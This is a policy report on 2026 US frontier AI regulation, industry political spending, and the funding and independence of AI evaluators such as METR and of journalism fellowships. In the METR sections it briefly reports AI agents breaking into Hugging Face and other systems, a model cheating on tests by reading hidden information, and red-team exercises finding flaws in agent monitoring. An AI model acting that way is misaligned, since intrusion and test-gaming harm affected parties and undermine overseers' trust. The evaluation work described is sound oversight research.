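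The same month, Anthropic (2026) said in its *Advanced AI Framework* that Congress should not pre-empt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures the company was proposing. Even then, it said, states should keep their authority over everything outside a few specific functions, and obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued.

A suspicious reader could still see a benefit for Anthropic in this, because fifty different sets of rules favour companies with many lawyers. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made a related argument at a panel, saying that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible for privacy or age verification rules, which affect almost every online service, but it's a weak argument against frontier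 safety laws, which don't apply to most small businesses. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement, so a company that has complied in California has already done most of what the other two require.

The debate in Congress has moved towards Anthropic's position. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would have imposed a three-year pre-emption of state laws on how developers build models. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, turned its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July. After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan proposed letting stricter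 state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes by 1 December.

In its attack on the movement, The Stanford Review writes that Anthropic is the top contributor to Obernolte's campaign committee for 2025–26. If the money was meant to buy Anthropic's preferred policy, it had not done so by the time he introduced a bill restricting the states.

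### Do the thresholds protect small firms?

A rough calculation shows how high 10²⁶ operations is. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might reach 40 percent of that speed in a real training run.

*10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours*

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. No start-up with $40 million in revenue will cross that threshold by accident, and one that builds an app on someone else's model will stay far below it.

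A compute threshold protects small firms less over time, because computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the same run would cost about $35 million after four years, and many more companies could afford it. The revenue threshold helps because, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer in Illinois that passes 10²⁶ operations doesn't need an audit if it earns less than $500 million a year.

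So the claim that these laws crush small start-ups is mostly wrong, but companies just above the threshold have more reason to complain. Suppose an audit, including the staff to prepare for it, costs $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. The smaller company could probably afford it, but the burden is a hundred times heavier relative to its revenue, and it is the kind of company that might challenge Anthropic or OpenAI in a few years. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. Whether these requirements entrench the leading companies depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the audits and evaluations.

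Anthropic's own proposal would instead cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a start-up that had raised billions but had nothing on sale yet. That has a good safety reason, since a company without customers can still build a dangerous model. The test would also put new duties on some of the few newcomers that could overtake Anthropic. An outsider can't tell from the proposal which consideration mattered more to the people who wrote it.

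### How a large company could still gain

A law can help a company without keeping competitors out of the market if it requires what the company already does. SB 53 requires a safety framework, which Anthropic already had. A large competitor without one would have to write it, train staff to follow it and explain any changes. The rivals facing this cost are companies like Meta and xAI, which can easily afford it, so Anthropic's commercial advantage is small, though the benefit to its reputation may be larger.

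The people who write technical standards have more lasting influence. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop its test methods with the companies it tests. Khan points out that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill. At present, that's usually the companies. For example, if a standard assumes that developers keep their models on their own servers, even a careful developer of open models might fail it.

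**The choice of auditor** matters for a similar reason. In Illinois the developer hires its auditor, so it can look for the least demanding firm. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and calls it "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to companies, with a common industry fund paying for them. The FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and let the government withdraw a licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, welcomed the bill as a way to build a market for verification.

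In Illinois, auditors test whether a company complies with its own standards, so a developer with vague standards could pass more easily than one with strict standards. Anthropic's published standards are detailed, so this would be an odd result for a law meant to favour it.

Anthropic also goes further than OpenAI on enforcement. OpenAI's proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases. A regulator with that power could stop Anthropic's next product, which is a commercial risk for the company. But Anthropic presents a range of options for enforcement and says governments could start with a lighter approach. Its support for a strong regulator will be easier to judge when a legislature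 drafts a bill to create one.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story, and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

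| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action), Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) |
| Midterm spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time |

The two totals add up to about $117 million. Stan cites a tracker's lower total of $79 million, but that covers only House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). One of its affiliates is a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, so the published election totals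 probably don't include everything it spent.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one congressional candidate in New York, Alex Bores.

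Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat the author of a safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result showed that the industry's money could help punish a politician for writing such a law, but the spending also caused trouble for its donors. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew his planned second donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, also said he wouldn't give again.

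Public First did better in other races. It helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who led work on Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Critics can fairly say that a network with Anthropic's money behind it helped send the author of California's AI safety laws to Congress. But Wiener wrote SB 1047 before this network existed, and Anthropic was then asking him to weaken the bill.

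Anthropic says its own money didn't pay for any of these campaigns. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, and said both donations were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence a candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). Such a restriction has limited force because money given for education can free up other money for elections. Suppose a group planned to spend $20 million each on education and elections, and had raised $20 million from other donors. If a company gave it $20 million for education alone, the group could spend all of the other money on elections.

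OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while its president was one of the main donors to a group that wanted to override state laws, so the networks' fight doesn't divide the industry neatly into companies for and against safety laws. Those positions are compatible if the aim is to get acceptable laws in a few states, copy them in Congress and prevent other states from passing stricter ones. The election result also doesn't show that money decided the issue. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so a candidate had reason to favour regulation whoever paid for the advertisements.

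### When advocates and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic's safety policy, which Holden Karnofsky helped rewrite, gave advocates an obvious reason to criticise the company. Many effective altruists had understood earlier versions as a commitment to pause development if the models became too dangerous for the available safeguards. The February 2026 revision dropped that commitment. Anthropic said that if it held back alone, less responsible developers would take the lead.

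Critics inside the movement replied that this was the competitive pressure they had hoped Anthropic would resist. They also recalled Dario Amodei saying in 2022 that he wanted Anthropic to build models close to the best available, because studying the risks required them, but not to race ahead or build bigger models than anyone else. To these critics, the revised policy seemed to abandon that restraint.

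The reaction shows that ties to Anthropic didn't stop people in the movement from criticising it. It's weaker evidence about funded organisations, since someone with an unrelated job can write an angry post without risking a grant. Encode's support for the RAISE Act after Clark attacked the bill is better evidence, because one of Encode's funders, Jaan Tallinn, also has a stake in Anthropic. SB 1047's sponsors also proposed a stricter law than Anthropic wanted, although they accepted the amended version.

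However, none of the state laws in the table would have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment. SB 53, which was already in force in February 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and give reasons. Safety groups with effective altruist funding helped write the law. They may have settled for these terms because SB 1047 had failed and nothing stronger could pass. Pause campaigners can reasonably suspect that friendship with Anthropic made the compromise easier to accept.

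### Calls to slow down

The 2026 calls for slower AI development may be a weaker test of self-interest than they first appear, because some came from within the AI companies, which would normally want to release better products sooner. The July open letter came from the companies' employees, and on 12 September Amodei urged the government and the leading companies to coordinate on limiting the pace. The Stanford Review reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed his essay within hours.

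A slowdown that applies to every company can be profitable, though. Imagine two companies that each earn $30 billion a year from their current models and spend $20 billion a year on new ones, mostly to keep up with each other. If both halve their development spending and keep their customers, each saves $10 billion. If only one cuts its spending and loses half of its customers to the other, it saves $10 billion but loses $15 billion in revenue. Each company would therefore gain from slowing down only if the other did too.

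Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits that example closely. In February it dropped what many had taken as a promise to pause on its own, and in September it called for everyone to slow down together. A company protecting its profits would do this, but so would one that feared a race and believed stopping alone would achieve nothing.

The endorsements from Anthropic's rivals are similarly hard to interpret. They make it less likely that the plan was a trick to hold those rivals back, as Erickson suspects, since Altman and Musk would have noticed. The plan could still have favored all the leading companies over newcomers. But Amodei published the essay about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when it might have put off investors who were paying for rapid growth. A limit that bound Anthropic even if its competitors refused to accept it would be much stronger evidence that the company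 was putting safety ahead of profit.

### Why agreement is hard to tell from capture

Suppose an advocate and Anthropic both support mandatory audits. The advocate may have been persuaded by the evidence, or may have avoided ideas that Anthropic's shareholders dislike. The movement may also have influenced the company. Many of Anthropic's early staff shared the movement's ideas about AI before the company had any money to give, so the advocate and the company could agree because they started from the same beliefs.

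Safety groups were campaigning for SB 1047 in 2024, well before the gifts promised by Anthropic's employees and founders could pay anyone's salary, so those gifts can't explain the groups' position then. However, Moskovitz and Tallinn, who were earlier donors, had already owned shares in Anthropic for three years, so the timing doesn't rule out their influence.

An advocacy group's public support for popular, moderate bills is weak evidence of its motives, because a sincere group and one captured by industry would both support them. For example, Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that large AI developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

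A bill that Anthropic lobbied hard against would be more informative. It might order every frontier developer to stop training when its safeguards fell short, even if a competitor in another country continued. If groups that depend on Anthropic's shareholders and staff for funding campaigned for such a bill, and donors kept funding them, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had captured them. If the groups stayed silent, they might be protecting Anthropic or might simply think the bill was bad.

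## Can evaluators and journalists paid by these funders be independent?

Evaluators and journalists can keep some independence from donors with stakes in AI companies. METR, the best-known evaluator, takes no money from AI companies, doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its donors, and has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. But its staff have ties to the companies, and it needs access that the companies can withdraw. In journalism, the Tarbell Center says that its donors have no say over stories, but their money still affects which subjects get a reporter.

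### What METR does and who pays for it

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves, based on how long the tasks take people. It also reviews companies' risk reports, investigates incidents and looks for weaknesses in the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

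Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) traces METR to a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano ran. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team and made it independent in 2023. That year Christiano became one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so METR had a link to Anthropic's governance from the start.

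The first large sum came in 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It needs large sums partly because of salaries. Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, explains that checking companies' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those companies. Even with the money, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

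METR's website lists funders including foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It also lists people from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, the UK's AI Security Institute, and donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

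METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The restriction on employee donations will matter more once Anthropic's staff can give away most of their shares. It doesn't cover early investors like Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The companies do give METR large amounts of free tokens, the units they charge by when people use their models. These tokens are worth money. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could presumably buy tokens for models already on sale, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model or to the company's internal records.

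METR names donors without saying how much each gave. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, discloses more. Its *Support us* page lists the date and amount of every donation of at least $70,000, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch is plainly more dependent on Coefficient than METR appears to be, but its readers can use the list to judge the extent of that dependence.

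### Bass's accusation, link by link

Two days after Dario Amodei proposed METR as an evaluator of Anthropic in September 2026, Kevin Bass claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says Anthropic doesn't pay it, which would make the claim literally false. Bass's full argument is that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares finance Good Ventures, which finances the organisations that fund METR, so METR cannot risk disrupting Anthropic's growth. Protos describes the chain differently, with Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures both supporting METR.

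| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit | Documented | Forbes reported it and Moskovitz confirms that a foundation holds the shares |
| The nonprofit is Good Ventures | Inferred | Moskovitz says "our foundation", but the tax filing doesn't name Anthropic |
| The shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Disputed | Probably untrue in September, possible since the listing |
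| Good Ventures pays for most of Coefficient's grants | Documented | Coefficient describes the arrangement openly |
| Coefficient or Good Ventures funds METR | Inferred | Neither is on METR's list of named donors |
| METR can't afford to harm Anthropic | Disputed | METR has criticised Anthropic's safety case in public |

Moskovitz and Berger replied that Moskovitz doesn't profit personally and that the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient, but neither point addresses whether the couple's money reaches METR. METR comes closer to addressing this in its conflict-of-interest policy, where, according to Protos, it says that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

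The public record shows no direct grant from Coefficient or Good Ventures to METR. METR's list of funders ends with "many others", however, so their absence from it doesn't prove that neither has given anything. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also says that its confidentiality rules cover funding, so some details may never be public. Money could also have reached METR indirectly, through the Audacious Project or the pooled funds, whose own donors METR doesn't name, but this is unproven.

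Coefficient's money reaches people who work with METR. Its grantee Redwood Research joined METR in investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. TNW reported that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. A critic can reasonably say that Redwood and METR belong to the same small professional community, and that Coefficient funds a good part of it.

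Tallinn gives critics a better-documented route from an Anthropic investor to METR, because METR lists donations recommended by the fund he backs. How much this matters depends on amounts that METR doesn't publish. The money at risk can be estimated by multiplying along the chain:

*share of METR's budget at risk = donor's share of METR's budget × Anthropic's share of donor's assets*

If a donor supplied 10 percent of METR's budget and held half of its assets in Anthropic shares, the collapse of Anthropic would put 5 percent of METR's budget at risk, which METR could survive. The same calculation applies to Bass's chain. Even if Anthropic shares were most of Good Ventures' portfolio, METR would be in danger only if Good Ventures also supplied a large part of METR's budget. A small donor can still have influence if the staff like the donor or hope for more money.

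Bass also mentions METR's "parent organizations", but METR has had none since it left the Alignment Research Center in 2023. His remark that people in the field "just shuffle between organizations" is more accurate.

### What METR has published about Anthropic and OpenAI

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This was awkward for a company that markets itself as the careful one, although METR did not say that the risk was high, only that Anthropic had failed to show it was low.

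METR published two versions of this review because Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. Each version includes an appendix on how the two differ (METR, 2026), and the updated version keeps the criticism. METR handled its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way (METR, 2026). Letting a company respond before the final review resembles ordinary scientific peer review, but it can also give the company a chance to win the reviewer over. Because METR publishes both versions, readers can check whether its criticism changed.

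Bass could answer that alarming findings help Anthropic, since he thinks fear drives hype for its models. That might explain a report that Claude can do something dangerous, but not a report that Anthropic's reasons for calling Claude safe are inadequate, because the latter gives customers, investors and regulators a reason to trust the company less.

METR's *Updates* and *Featured Research* list at least seven publications about Anthropic and five about OpenAI between October 2025 and early November 2026. Another report covered both companies, plus Google and Meta. Five of the seven publications on Anthropic review risk reports that Anthropic wrote, so METR was mostly judging the company's own case on questions the company had chosen. The OpenAI publications, by contrast, include tests of models and the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR and Redwood reconstructed a real attack.

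The fairest comparison is between two nearly identical exercises. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found "a number of" new vulnerabilities. METR published both results, and its summaries show no obvious favouritism.

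OpenAI has had more damaging headlines than Anthropic. Business Standard notes that METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by reading hidden information. But OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and a neutral evaluator would have reported that too. A better test of even-handedness would be an equally thorough investigation of the three break-ins by Claude that Anthropic disclosed in July.

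### Who can edit or block a report

METR had almost no power to inform the public about its early tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* relays METR's warning that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

By March 2026 METR could read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and comment on what the company had removed from the public version. METR (2026) lists its criteria for judging redactions, which include whether it agrees with the company's stated reasons and whether the redactions are fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency. Readers still can't see the removed text, but they do get METR's opinion on whether it should have been removed.

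The terms improved again in October. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute those without revealing the withheld information.

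Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could say, in order to protect trade secrets. The concern has some basis, since details of how a company trains a model can be both a commercial secret and the best evidence of a risk. But for the same reason, the company's lawyers and the evaluator will often disagree about the most important passages.

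### Why embedded evaluators raised the stakes

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any agreement to slow down.

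That would give METR a much more important job. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to halve their spending on new models, each would want proof that the other had done so. An evaluator too lenient towards Anthropic would mislead the public and also give Anthropic a commercial advantage over a rival that had kept its word. A social tie would therefore matter a great deal, even though it hardly matters when METR reviews a document.

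Four days after the essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people he had lived with or dated.

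METR deserves credit for the admission, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows that the field's rules on such conflicts have large gaps. Bak-Coleman examined AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum whose checklist METR fills in. The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the company "simultaneously", but none specifically about recent jobs or job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

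METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, two weeks before the company's listing. An evaluator involved in it was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still accurately answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites the report's own disclosures for them. But disclosing the conflict didn't remove it, and the simplest remedy would have been to take that person off the assessment.

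He also points out that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, which readers would need to know to judge a case like Tallinn's. Conflicts can also work against the company under review. In November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, and if it still owns the stake, it is a part-owner of a firm with access to its main rival.

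The hope of future access is a harder problem than any of these, because no disclosure form can capture it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test better than the operational part. Protos reported that METR's agreement with Anthropic would run for eight weeks. An evaluator that found a serious flaw in week six and had to discuss an extension in week seven might worry about how Anthropic would react to the finding, even if Anthropic made no threats.

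A harsh report could also protect METR, because after Amodei's promise, Anthropic would be badly embarrassed if it threw METR out over a critical finding. That protection works as long as journalists pay attention and METR has little to fear from losing one client's goodwill.

### Tarbell, Transformer and the choice of subject

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and Coefficient's records show two awards worth $3.7 million. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

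Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors have any control over what fellows write, and that it picks fellows for journalistic excellence and knowledge of AI, "not ideological alignment". The newsrooms edit and check the stories as they would any others. Journalists call this kind of separation a firewall, and it protects a reporter whose finished story annoys a donor.

A funder can affect which subjects a newspaper covers without interfering in any article. For example, a newspaper that can afford nine reporters might accept a tenth, paid for by a donor, to cover AI. That reporter might write 50 accurate articles a year without interference. If a different donor had paid for a reporter on hospitals, readers would have got 50 accurate articles about hospitals instead. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner, so a free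 reporter was worth a lot to the newsroom.

The *Examiner*'s evidence that the fellows push their donors' cause is mixed. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, but it also counted stories on chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, biased models and the energy use of data centres, the present harms that Timnit Gebru accused effective altruists of neglecting. The review didn't compare the fellows with AI reporters on ordinary salaries at the same outlets, who may well write about much the same things, so it can't show how much the money changed the fellows' coverage.

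NBC handled disclosure well when its Tarbell fellow wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute. It told readers that the institute helps fund Tarbell. A similar note about Coefficient would also need to say that its main donors have invested in Anthropic, which few readers know.

Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient, has a more direct conflict when it covers Anthropic's philanthropy, because Coefficient hopes to receive some of those donations. Its coverage of Anthropic as a company doesn't look protective. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* led its news with Claude's break-ins and noted that they had gone unnoticed for months. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* compared how Anthropic and its rivals hire outside experts to the revolving door between regulators and industry.

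These articles are good evidence that Transformer's writers can criticise Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence that the publication's general outlook is independent of its funders. Transformer assumes that advanced AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and a donor can choose to fund a publication because it holds that view.

### Other ways to pay

**Company fees** would make evaluators depend on the companies they examine instead of on donors. An evaluator with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left over a report. Illinois has accepted this risk by letting developers hire their own auditors. Congress is debating a bill to license auditors federally, which would reduce the risk because an auditor that could lose its licence has a reason to resist a client, although the client would still pay it. The bill's first draft also called for auditors to judge whether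 a company's safety measures are good enough, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

METR already receives some money from Britain and the European Union, which makes it less dependent on wealthy Americans. But government funding can also threaten an evaluator's independence. In the United States, an administration whose president reportedly called the AI safety cause a hoax could cut an evaluator's budget, or favor one that found American models safe. Berger told Smith that government institutes have also had trouble keeping staff. He thinks philanthropy should train experts before governments are ready to regulate, so that regulators can later hire them.

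A levy on the whole industry, like the common fund that Anthropic has suggested, would stop any one company from cutting off its evaluator's funding. If frontier developers earned $200 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise $100 million, more than METR secured in commitments during its record six months. The weak point would be the board that hands out the money, since companies with seats on it could steer contracts towards lenient evaluators. The budget would also shrink if the industry's revenue did.

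A mixture of these sources would probably be safer than any one of them, and METR's list of donors is already more varied than Bass's chain suggests. But more money from better sources still wouldn't give an evaluator access to Anthropic. That would require a law that gives evaluators a right of access and stops companies from replacing them over a critical report.

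## What has research in other fields found about funding and conclusions?

Drug studies favour the drug about 27 percent more often when its manufacturer pays for them than when someone else does, even though the methods look just as rigorous. Telling readers who paid doesn't reliably correct for this, and in some experiments it made advice worse. People in AI safety have reason to take these findings seriously, but the findings don't carry over directly, because a drug maker profits from favourable results about its product, while AI safety groups mostly publish bad news about AI.

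### Drug trials and passive smoking

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

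The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship mattered. They concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings, but part of the gap might arise without bias, because a company that tests only its most promising drugs will get more good results than a university that tests everything.

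Industry-sponsored trials seem to produce slightly less favourable results when someone outside the industry shares the cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

The gap was far larger in review articles on passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 of them in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). When Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, a tobacco tie was the only factor still associated with the conclusion.

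Review articles depend more on judgement than trials do, because the author decides which studies to include and how far to trust each one. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is closer to a review than to a trial, so the tobacco result may be the more relevant warning, although tobacco is an extreme case. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the industry's lawyers looked for academics who already sympathised with it, so some of those 29 authors may have held the same opinion before they received any money.

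### How honest studies can mislead

Gaps like these can appear even when every trial is honest and carefully run. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the Cochrane review, lists several points at which a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to writing up the conclusions. A company with a new cholesterol drug could test it against a placebo, even though doctors want to know whether it works better than the pill they already prescribe. If the company did compare the two, it could choose a low dose of the older pill. It could also measure cholesterol after three months instead of heart attacks after ten years.

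Selective publication could produce the whole gap in drug results by itself. For example, a company and a university might each run 100 trials and each get 50 favourable results. If the university publishes all its trials and the company withholds 21 of its unfavourable ones, 50 of the company's 79 published trials will be favourable. That is 63 percent, or 1.27 times the university's rate.

A careful reader would find nothing wrong with the company's 79 papers. Lundh and colleagues found that industry trials were no worse than others on most standard measures of quality, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But conclusions matched results 17 percent less often in industry studies than in others.

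Tobacco companies often influenced research by choosing which questions to fund. In 1986 their Council for Tobacco Research boasted that it had given more than $130 million to independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

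AI researchers face similar choices. An experiment on whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a dangerous virus could compare chatbot users with amateurs who have a search engine or with amateurs who have neither tool. The second comparison will make the chatbot look more dangerous. The researchers could score a written quiz or laboratory work, and they might not publish if the chatbot made no difference. A funder who wanted reassurance could instead push each of these choices toward making the chatbot look safe.

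### What disclosure does

The usual remedy is to tell readers about the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by having students guess the value of coins in jars. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the fullest account. The 147 students were either guessers or advisers. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one group, guessers could read in large bold type under the advice that their adviser profited from high guesses.

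The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

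Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their advice by $4. Guessers moved further from the advice than before, but only by about $2.50. They made larger errors and earned less money, though the difference in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount what they said. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading people after giving a warning.

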